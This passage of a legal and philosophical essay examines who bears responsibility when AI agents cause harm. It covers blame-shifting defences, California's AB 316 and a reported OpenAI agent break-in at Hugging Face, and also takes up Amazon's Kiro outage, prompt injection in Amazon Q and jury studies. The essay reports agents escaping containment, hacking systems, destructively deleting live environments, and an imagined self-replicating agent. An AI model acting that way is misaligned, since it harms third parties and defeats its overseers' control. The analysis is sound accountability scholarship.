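Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including judging their character, demanding their reasons and imposing sanctions, and that one of these can fail while others still work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks defenders of the idea to specify when gaps occur and why they would matter. He considers the worries that gaps have bad consequences and that they break the rules of war, and finds neither persuasive.

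Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take gaps more seriously, but distinguish four kinds in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The first concerns culpability, or deserved blame. Two concern accountability, in which people owe an explanation either to those their conduct affects or, as public officials do, to the public. The fourth concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Compensation is a separate matter, since an insurer can pay a victim even when no one has done wrong.

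These distinctions make the gap in blame much less serious. When nobody is to blame for an accident, the victim can still receive money and an account of what happened. But someone has to provide each, and a company that escapes blame may try to avoid both. Königs is right that a gap in blame need not be a disaster, provided that some rule makes a particular party explain and pay.

### "The AI acted on its own"

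When there is no user to blame, the maker of an AI agent can blame the agent instead. This is an odd excuse, because the agent is the maker's own product. A carmaker who said its car had swerved on its own would be admitting to a defect. The excuse works only if people think of the AI as a separate party.

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's rules did not allow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, the airline argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him $812.02.

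The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging California's governor to sign the same bill, gives an example from outside the courts. A company's chatbot had urged a user who claimed to be a child to commit suicide. When a researcher complained, the company declined to act, saying that moderation would be "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts".

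### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Few companies would repeat Air Canada's argument in court, but some critics think the industry's vocabulary also shifts blame from the company to its AI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to both words in accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that a model has no intent or knowledge of its own and that its outputs result from human decisions. Investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it". The essay draws on their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which classifies the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

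Nguyen and colleagues cite a sequence of decisions spanning 64 days. The first warning signs appeared on 26 May, followed by the alerts and the restart that preceded the break-in. After OpenAI had confirmed that its own models were involved, it took three more days to shut down the research models, on 23 July. It stopped training and running them on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one last version still active. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They call this telling, though the timing alone would not prove a connection.

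The sequence strongly suggests that managers had several chances to prevent the break-in. The essay's claim that they ignored the warnings is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, writes that nobody at the company understood the significance of the message board in May. Managers can be culpable for failing to understand a warning, but that is a different fault from understanding it and carrying on.

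Nguyen and colleagues also claim there is no evidence that the agents were beyond control. OpenAI could have switched them off, but its early July attempt to contain them failed within about a day of the restart.

The best reply to the essay is that misalignment is a real technical cause. Lax testing alone can hardly explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved so much more often than the other models in AISI's test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, attributes the incident to gaps in both alignment and control, and cites media reports that people had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such incidents. If those reports are right, the misalignment resulted partly from a management decision.

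Misalignment does not excuse a developer, just as bad handling did not excuse the maker of the Corvair. An inquiry that leaves out misalignment and covers only alerts, staffing and sandboxes could miss the rewards in OpenAI's training, much as NHTSA's survey could miss faults inside a car. Changing those rewards is one of the most important design remedies.

Both sides can find support in the case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since brought against OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the company's response that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That response is close to what Nguyen and colleagues feared, since it presents misalignment as an industry-wide condition rather than something OpenAI did. But Bonta also describes the models' behaviour in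 his complaint, and he still blames the company for it, accusing OpenAI of having "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models that fail to follow instructions".

### What California's law bars

AB 316, the bill that the Senate committee analysed, took effect on 1 January 2026 as California Civil Code section 1714.46. In civil cases, it bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the gym booking had happened in California, neither Anthropic nor Andrew Bird could have defended a claim by arguing that the agent did it by itself.

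The section leaves every other defence in place, expressly including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets a defendant present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault, meaning their share of the blame. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had opposed an earlier version without these clauses, fearing that judges would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, Senate amendments ended the opposition and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

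The law passed easily, which is a sign of how little it changes. It creates no new duty or ground for suing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, which in a negligence claim means a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. A developer who took reasonable care can win without mentioning the AI's autonomy. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which sponsored the bill, said the bill aimed to make AI companies "equally responsible or not responsible" as the makers and users of other machines.

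Much will depend on how judges treat foreseeability. A defendant cannot argue that the agent caused the harm, but can still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did. The two arguments would often rest on the same facts. The second becomes harder to make with each published incident, because a developer who has read about the Hugging Face break-in can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. Defendants can also still argue comparative fault, which allows them to blame the user.

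### The suits over Hugging Face

AB 316 may get an early test in a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that nobody appears to have publicly sued an AI developer before over damage done by its own rogue AI. Hugging Face itself has not joined the suit. LASST is not seeking damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter computers without authorisation. It argues that another escape is likely, citing other incidents, including an attack on the software service RubyGems in May.

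The hard question is what OpenAI knew, because California's computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

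AB 316 is not enough to establish the claim about the agents. The law stops OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but it does not treat what an agent knew as the company's knowledge. The claim about employees avoids that problem, but wilful blindness normally means suspecting the truth and choosing not to check. The restart of 7 July offers some support for that, since OpenAI had just found agents in control of an internal service. But staff who only failed to put the facts together were careless, which does not count as knowledge.

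LASST can avoid this problem because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones. It can therefore challenge decisions such as disabling the cyber filters and setting agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. LASST must also show that it has standing, the right to bring the case, and argues that it does because it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023, in a medical association's suit against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on standing or the theory of knowledge.

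State governments have more power to investigate than a non-profit does. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) asking it to preserve its records and to stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run one safely. They argued that earlier red flags had put the company "on notice". Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Montana, Florida, the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee have also opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

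California went furthest, suing on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state bases its case on unfair competition and public nuisance (a wrong against rights the community shares). Neither claim requires proof that an OpenAI employee knew about the break-in as it happened. Bonta argues instead that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is seeking court orders, repayment of money lost through the alleged practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

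Part of this case is about answerability rather than blame. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state also alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and points to its technical report and the independent one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would recognise the problem, since people can demand that a company explain itself long before they agree on whether to blame it.

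Some members of Congress want to change the knowledge test. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone liable for hacking that no human intended, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026, in Chinese). According to the same report, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone knew of the particular attack. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a House bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Neither bill is law yet.

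### Employees, animals and explosives

For centuries, courts have held one party liable for harm that another caused. Soon after the break-in, the online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed treating whatever an AI does as the act of whoever deploys it, under both criminal and civil law. People replying argued about whether an AI system is more like an employee, an animal or a machine. Each comparison would apply an existing legal rule, and none of those rules requires a user to be at fault.

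An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Courts can hold the employer liable even if it had forbidden the way the employee did the job. Like an employee, an agent pursues an assigned task for somebody else's benefit and decides how to do it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a task OpenAI had set, which makes them more like an overzealous salesman than an employee who commits a crime unrelated to work.

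The comparison with an employer fails because an employer answers for an employee's wrong only if the employee broke a duty, and an AI agent has no legal duties. The forum post tries to avoid this problem by asking whether the AI itself had the required intent, but courts have no settled way to answer that question. The post's critics also noted that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single act of misconduct by a junior employee. But prosecutors can still charge the employee, and the company can dismiss them, which gives a human worker reasons to behave that an agent lacks. It is also unclear whether the user or the developer would count as the employer, since the user sets the task but the developer trained the agent and can retrain it.

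The law can hold an animal's keeper liable without finding that the animal did wrong. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully they confine it. For a dog, the keeper traditionally had to know that this particular dog was dangerous, although California and many other places have dropped that condition for bites. An AI agent is like an animal in that it acts without its keeper's direction, but the keeper decides how much freedom it has. The knowledge condition also fits, since by 7 July OpenAI had seen what its agents did when they could not complete a task.

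But animal law holds the keeper liable and largely ignores the breeder. That suits OpenAI's case, because the company both trained the agents and ran them. In the gym case, it would make Bird liable for a tendency that came from someone else's training and that he could not correct. Unlike a dog, a model exists in thousands of copies at once, so harm caused by one copy is evidence about all the others. A rule that charges only the keeper of that copy would leave out the developer, who is best able to fix them all.

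One reply to the post agreed that a dog's owner should pay for a victim's stitches but called it "deranged" to treat the owner as having intentionally bitten someone. This is a good objection to criminal liability without fault, but not to civil liability, because requiring someone to pay for a harm doesn't imply that they intended it.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities grew out of an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had contractors build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he himself had not been negligent. American courts apply a version of the rule to activities such as blasting. They mainly ask whether a serious risk of physical harm remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether the activity is uncommon.

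Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities could plausibly apply to testing an unreleased model's ability to attack software with its filters off. Few organisations run such tests, and a model that escapes can hurt people who have no part in them. However, the harm at Hugging Face was to data and systems, not to people or buildings, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it. OpenAI also found that better monitoring would have raised the alarm in time, which counts against strict liability because a risk that reasonable care would remove belongs under negligence. The rule fits ordinary agents even less well, because tasks such as booking gym classes are neither uncommon nor dangerous.

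If, as OpenAI argues publicly, no laboratory has solved misalignment, the company looks less negligent for having failed to solve it. But strict liability exists for serious risks that remain despite everyone's best efforts, so the same argument exposes OpenAI to that rule. A developer that instead argues care would have been enough exposes itself to a negligence claim.

Another reply to the post pointed out that liability without fault also gives companies good reason to study their models' dangers. A company that pays only when it was negligent may avoid such research, because the results could later prove that it knew of the danger. This is a strong argument for strict civil liability in tests like OpenAI's, where one organisation trains the model, runs it and keeps the gains. The argument is much weaker for agents in everyday use, unless the rule makes the developer liable rather than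 only the user.

### An agent that nobody runs

All three rules depend on finding an employer, a keeper or someone who carries on the activity. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, then imagines an agent called Lucy that has moved its own money into a wallet only it controls, rented a server and copied itself there. Nobody gives Lucy instructions or can trace where it came from. No one has documented such an agent, though Lopez argues that no existing technology would prevent one.

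Somebody started Lucy. If that person was careless or malicious, they are responsible for the harm, and the only problem is that investigators lack the evidence to identify them, as after a hit-and-run. There would be a responsibility gap only if everyone in Lucy's history had taken reasonable care, which is hard to believe when someone let an agent with no off switch acquire money and a server.

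Better records would help with tracing. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Lopez also describes the Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched in November 2026 that would let people check who is behind an agent, much as the internet's naming system helps them check who is behind a website. Such systems work best for agents whose operators want to be found, but they could still make an unregistered agent less dangerous if banks and hosting companies refused to deal with it.

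Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who loses possession of an animal generally remains its keeper in law until another person takes over. A similar rule for AI agents would hold the last operator liable for an agent that was no longer under anyone's control, which would give operators a reason to keep control of their agents. Victims would still go uncompensated if the last operator could not be identified or had no money.

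In Britain, insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, so careful drivers help pay for harm they didn't cause. AI developers could finance a similar fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they sell or use. It would compensate the people Lucy harmed even if nobody was found to be at fault, but somebody would still have to find the server and turn it off.

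## Where the product ends and the user begins

The comparison's second premise is that observers can tell the product and the user apart. This held well enough for cars, but it often fails for general-purpose AI agents.

### Four ways the line blurs

An agent may operate other products as if it were the customer. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live site from duplicates, and it erased the live site along with a database holding years of course data. Grigorev was using Claude Code, which was in turn using his cloud account. When a person and an agent log in with the same credentials, the cloud provider cannot easily tell which of them sent a command.

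A user's instructions and permissions can also become part of how the product behaves. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon uses Kiro, an agent the company also sells, to investigate faults. The team runs the same software as its customers, but has added a file of operating rules, 107 playbooks and read-only access to cloud accounts. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and supplies it to every later session. The agent also drafts new playbooks for engineers to review. A customer could install the same version of Kiro and get an agent that behaves quite differently.

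Companies that build on a model, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, become part-makers of the product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026), a study of mock jurors, suggests that two such companies can settle by contract who bears which risk. That works for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a small clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters has no such bargaining power. If the model then gives reckless advice, neither the clinic nor the developer may be able to tell whether the fault came from the original training or from the letters. A contract between them also doesn't establish, for an injured patient, which of them made the product defective.

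Finally, a third party can give an agent instructions through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. An agent receives its orders and its working material in the same form, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can steer it as if the user had typed it. In 2025 a hacker added a plain-English instruction to Amazon's coding assistant Q, telling it to wipe users' computers, and Amazon sent it out in an official release, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The commands probably wouldn't have worked. An attacker could also hide the same words in a web page, without tampering with the product as this hacker did.

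If agents had their own credentials and developers logged everything an agent read, an investigator could often tell an agent's command from a person's, or find the planted sentence. These measures would help less when the behaviour comes from the model and the user's files together. The behaviour then can't be divided into the product's share and the user's, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width. An investigator can still ask what would have happened if the model or the files had been different, and that question is useful in the best-documented dispute so far.

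### The Kiro dispute

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI tool made by Amazon, had caused an outage in the company's own cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out both sides. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee described at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent fix a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

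Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called AI's involvement a coincidence.

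Amazon also disputed the newspaper's account of the second outage. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that an agent had deleted anything. The rest of this discussion assumes that the newspaper's sources were right about the deletion.

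### What another tool would have done

Amazon's defence rests on a comparison with other tools, so one can test it by changing one thing at a time.

With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, and customers would have noticed nothing. Amazon is therefore right that the access controls were a cause. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, similarly told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access to live systems without peer review, "AI or not".

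If the engineer had used an ordinary tool with equally broad permissions, the environment would most likely have survived unless a person had instructed the tool to delete it. A script deletes an environment only if somebody has written the command to do so. Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description, can destroy and rebuild a component when certain parts of the description change, but it follows fixed rules and normally lists what it will destroy and waits for approval. Neither tool would have come up with deletion as a way to solve a problem, because neither searches for solutions.

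A person with the same permissions might have done worse. In February 2017 an AWS engineer mistyped a command and took far more servers offline than intended, which disrupted a large part of the web for several hours. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave fewer than a safe minimum running.

So the permissions would have let any tool do the same, but few other tools would have done it. The excess permissions made the outage possible, but it happened because of what the agent chose to do. NHTSA's rule of assigning a crash to the last failure in the chain would have assigned the outage to Kiro. Amazon attributed it to an earlier mistake by a person.

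The appeal to Kiro's default settings doesn't establish whether Kiro requested approval for the deletion. Account permissions and approval requests are separate controls, and Amazon has explained only the permissions. If Kiro did request approval and the engineer approved the deletion, "user error" is a fair description. If someone had turned the requests off, or if the engineer had approved a vague plan without seeing that it involved deletion, the design of those requests matters too. The employee's remark that engineers let the agent work without intervention suggests that nobody approved each step, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

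Amazon was both the maker and the user of Kiro. Its employee ran the tool on Amazon's own system under Amazon's access rules, so blaming the user could not move any liability out of the company. It could protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells by subscription. The company had also pushed its staff to use the tool, with a target of 80% using it each week, according to Engadget. An outside customer in the same position would have been worse off, because Amazon would have been blaming someone outside the company.

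Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder thought these fit poorly with the claim of simple user error, though they don't strictly contradict it, since a second reviewer also catches human mistakes. But the Financial Times had reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that in both incidents the engineers didn't need the second approval such changes normally require. If so, Amazon had drawn the line between product and user in the wrong place, and mandatory review moved it. That remedy also doesn't protect customers, who must set up their own reviews.

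A month later, Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Nolan writes that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and again cited user error, though it conceded that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. "User error" describes only the engineer's trust in the tool, and leaves out the outdated page, the tool's wrong conclusion and the systems that failed to contain the damage.

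The point about default authorisation may also be weakening. In August Amazon announced Kiro Crew, which lets agents carry on with tasks such as moving systems "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). A maker who sells an agent to work unattended has little basis for blaming users who don't watch it. Somarouthu's team at Amazon reduces the risk through design. Its agent investigates faults through read-only accounts, so it cannot use them to delete an environment, however carelessly an engineer words the request.

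### Permissions as real choices

The user is still partly responsible. Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Users can require Claude Code to ask before particular actions, but Nolan notes that some programmers prefer not to, partly because it saves time. They benefit from that choice, so it is reasonable that they bear some of the consequences.

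Many of them also know the risk. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their projects. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-checking software and so profits from such worries, but the gap is wide, and the developers in it knowingly skip a precaution.

Under American law, someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be unfit can be liable for lending it, but this does not excuse the driver. By similar reasoning, an expert who gives an untested agent full control of a live database would be responsible for taking that risk, and the developer would still be responsible for an agent that deletes databases.

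How much a user's choice counts depends on what other options they had. The agent's developer decides whether it can ask for one folder or only for the whole disk, and which option is the default. Employers also influence the choice. An analyst told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster end up giving the AI "a bit too much latitude". When an engineer has to meet a usage target and a deadline, the manager's decision to set them counts for more than the engineer's choice.

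### The moral crumple zone

People tend to blame the person with formal authority over a machine, even when that person has little real control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft rather than flying them. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing, and the stall warning sounded whenever one of them began to correct the mistake. American news reports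 focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish traces part of this to certification. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. An agent's requests for permission could have the same effect. A developer can point out that the user approved the action, even if the request was the fortieth that afternoon and described the action in terms the user didn't understand.

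The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is an even closer case. Its software misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was not blameless, since she may well have been watching a television show at the time, but she had the job because the car could not yet drive safely without her.

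Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often it applies. The paper also includes a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

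The idea only partly fits the Kiro engineer. Nobody handed over control in an emergency, and someone had time to narrow the permissions beforehand. The idea would fit much better for a person supervising many agents at once, each working faster than anyone can read.

### How people assign blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame the human. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver steered correctly and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants then rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

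When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the human more. A machine that was the main driver received less blame when its backup was a person (57) than when its backup was another machine (68), although it had done the same thing in both stories.

The size of the gap varied a good deal across the five studies:

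| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Comparison with one-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Same articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with the makers of automated cars, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary, as they were for ordinary cars in the 1960s. The effect is consistent in direction, but a gap of 2.6 points in the most representative sample is a weak basis for predicting verdicts. In 2025, a Florida jury also held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot.

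*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports the opposite result from experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University. When partly automated cars crashed, participants blamed the automated system more than the human driver. They had read about crashes that the system caused, whereas in the earlier work people blamed the human more when both drivers had made mistakes. A maker therefore stands to gain from finding a second mistake and attributing it to the user.

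With AI agents, people seem to pay most attention to who chose the means. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts:

| What the user did | Blame for the user (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
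| Told the AI only to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither, as the AI set its own goal | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants shifted blame towards the AI as soon as it chose the method, and shifted no more when it also chose the goal. But they still gave a user who had asked for nothing illegal about half the maximum blame rating. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI. When the researchers added the developer, participants considered the developer an important cause and lowered their ratings for the user, but not for the AI. People may therefore blame the user more when an account mentions only a user and a tool, as Amazon's did, than when it also mentions who built the tool.

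A court can't fine an AI system, so any blame people give it has to go to someone else. To study who receives it, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about accidents such as data loss, and to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. About 36% gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the movement is calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. The experiment therefore shows that blame moves in this way but not how much. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously does not prevent this, because jurors can move the blame without a defendant prompting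 them.

All of these participants judged short invented stories, without hearing lawyers, examining evidence or deliberating with other jurors, so their answers are a better guide to first impressions than to verdicts.

### Moving the line by law

Legislators can decide where the product ends instead of leaving it to first impressions, and they have already had to try with self-driving cars. Around 2015, Google was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and asked NHTSA how it could meet federal safety standards that refer to a driver. The agency replied in February 2016 that, for several of those standards, it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, rather than any of the people in the car. But it could not resolve every conflict through interpretation. One rule still required a foot-operated brake, even though a self-driving system cannot operate a brake by foot.

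The letter concerned vehicle design and did not settle who pays for a crash or who gets the ticket. NHTSA has since begun changing the rules themselves, adapting its crash-protection standards to cars without manual controls in 2022 and announcing plans in September 2025 to revise other standards that assume a human driver. States make most traffic law, and since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

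Britain has drawn the line more completely. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who sits at the controls while an authorised system drives becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company must answer to the regulator for each authorised system. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car signals, provided it gives enough warning. A 2018 Act already requires the insurer to pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The protection for users is not yet in general use, since the government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

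These rules address much of what Elish criticised. A driver who gets too little warning does not take the blame for a failed handover. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to think an ordinary car can drive itself, so it will be harder for a maker to advertise autonomy and then insist after a crash that the driver was in control.

A similar law for AI agents would need something specific that regulators could test and authorise. The British government can test a driving system against the standard of a careful and competent human driver, on the kinds of road where the maker wants to use it. A general-purpose agent might book a holiday and rebuild a database on the same day, and no single test covers both. Regulators could instead authorise agents for particular tasks, such as making payments below a certain sum, and hold the developer responsible for how the agent carries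 them out. Outside those tasks, responsibility would still depend on who made which choices, and a user who had given the agent broad permissions would have to explain why.

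## Misuse as a legal defence when the product makes choices

In American courts, makers who blame a user mostly rely on three legal doctrines. Under the misuse defence, a maker is not liable if someone used the product in a way the maker could not reasonably have expected. Under comparative fault, jurors divide responsibility among the people who contributed to the harm, and in many states the maker pays only its share. A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as breaking the causal link between an earlier wrong and the harm, so the earlier wrongdoer owes nothing.

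The maker of a ladder with a weak top step can't call it unforeseeable that someone stood there, because every ladder maker knows that people do so despite the warning sticker. Jurors may still decide that the climber was 40% at fault and cut the award accordingly. If a neighbour had secretly sawn halfway through the step, that act would probably supersede the maker's carelessness. In each case the maker relies on something a person did, but the maker of an AI agent may have no such act to cite.

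### How a foreseeable crash became a design problem

In February 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. He sued General Motors, claiming that the car's design had made his injuries worse, though it had not caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer in a collision. It argued that collisions were not part of a car's intended use, even if the company could foresee that some cars would be in them. A federal appeals court had accepted that reasoning in another case in 1966, and the trial judge accepted it in Larsen's.

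In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit judges called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some point be in an accident that injured or killed someone. They concluded that collisions "with or without fault of the user" were foreseeable, and that General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries, though it did not have to build a foolproof car. The judges assumed, without finding, that the Corvair was defective in order to decide whether Larsen could sue.

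*Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, a later federal decision, calls Larsen's case the landmark for the "second collision" doctrine, which follows the distinction Nader had drawn in his book. After Larsen, engineers had to treat driver error much like rain or rough roads, as a condition the car would encounter.

Some earlier judges had been more favorable to manufacturers. The Eighth Circuit discussed a Texas case about an ignition switch that let drivers remove the key with the engine running. Texas law forbade leaving a running car unattended, and the judges in that case would not presume that General Motors should have expected its customers to break the law. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Larsen, since drivers break traffic laws every day.

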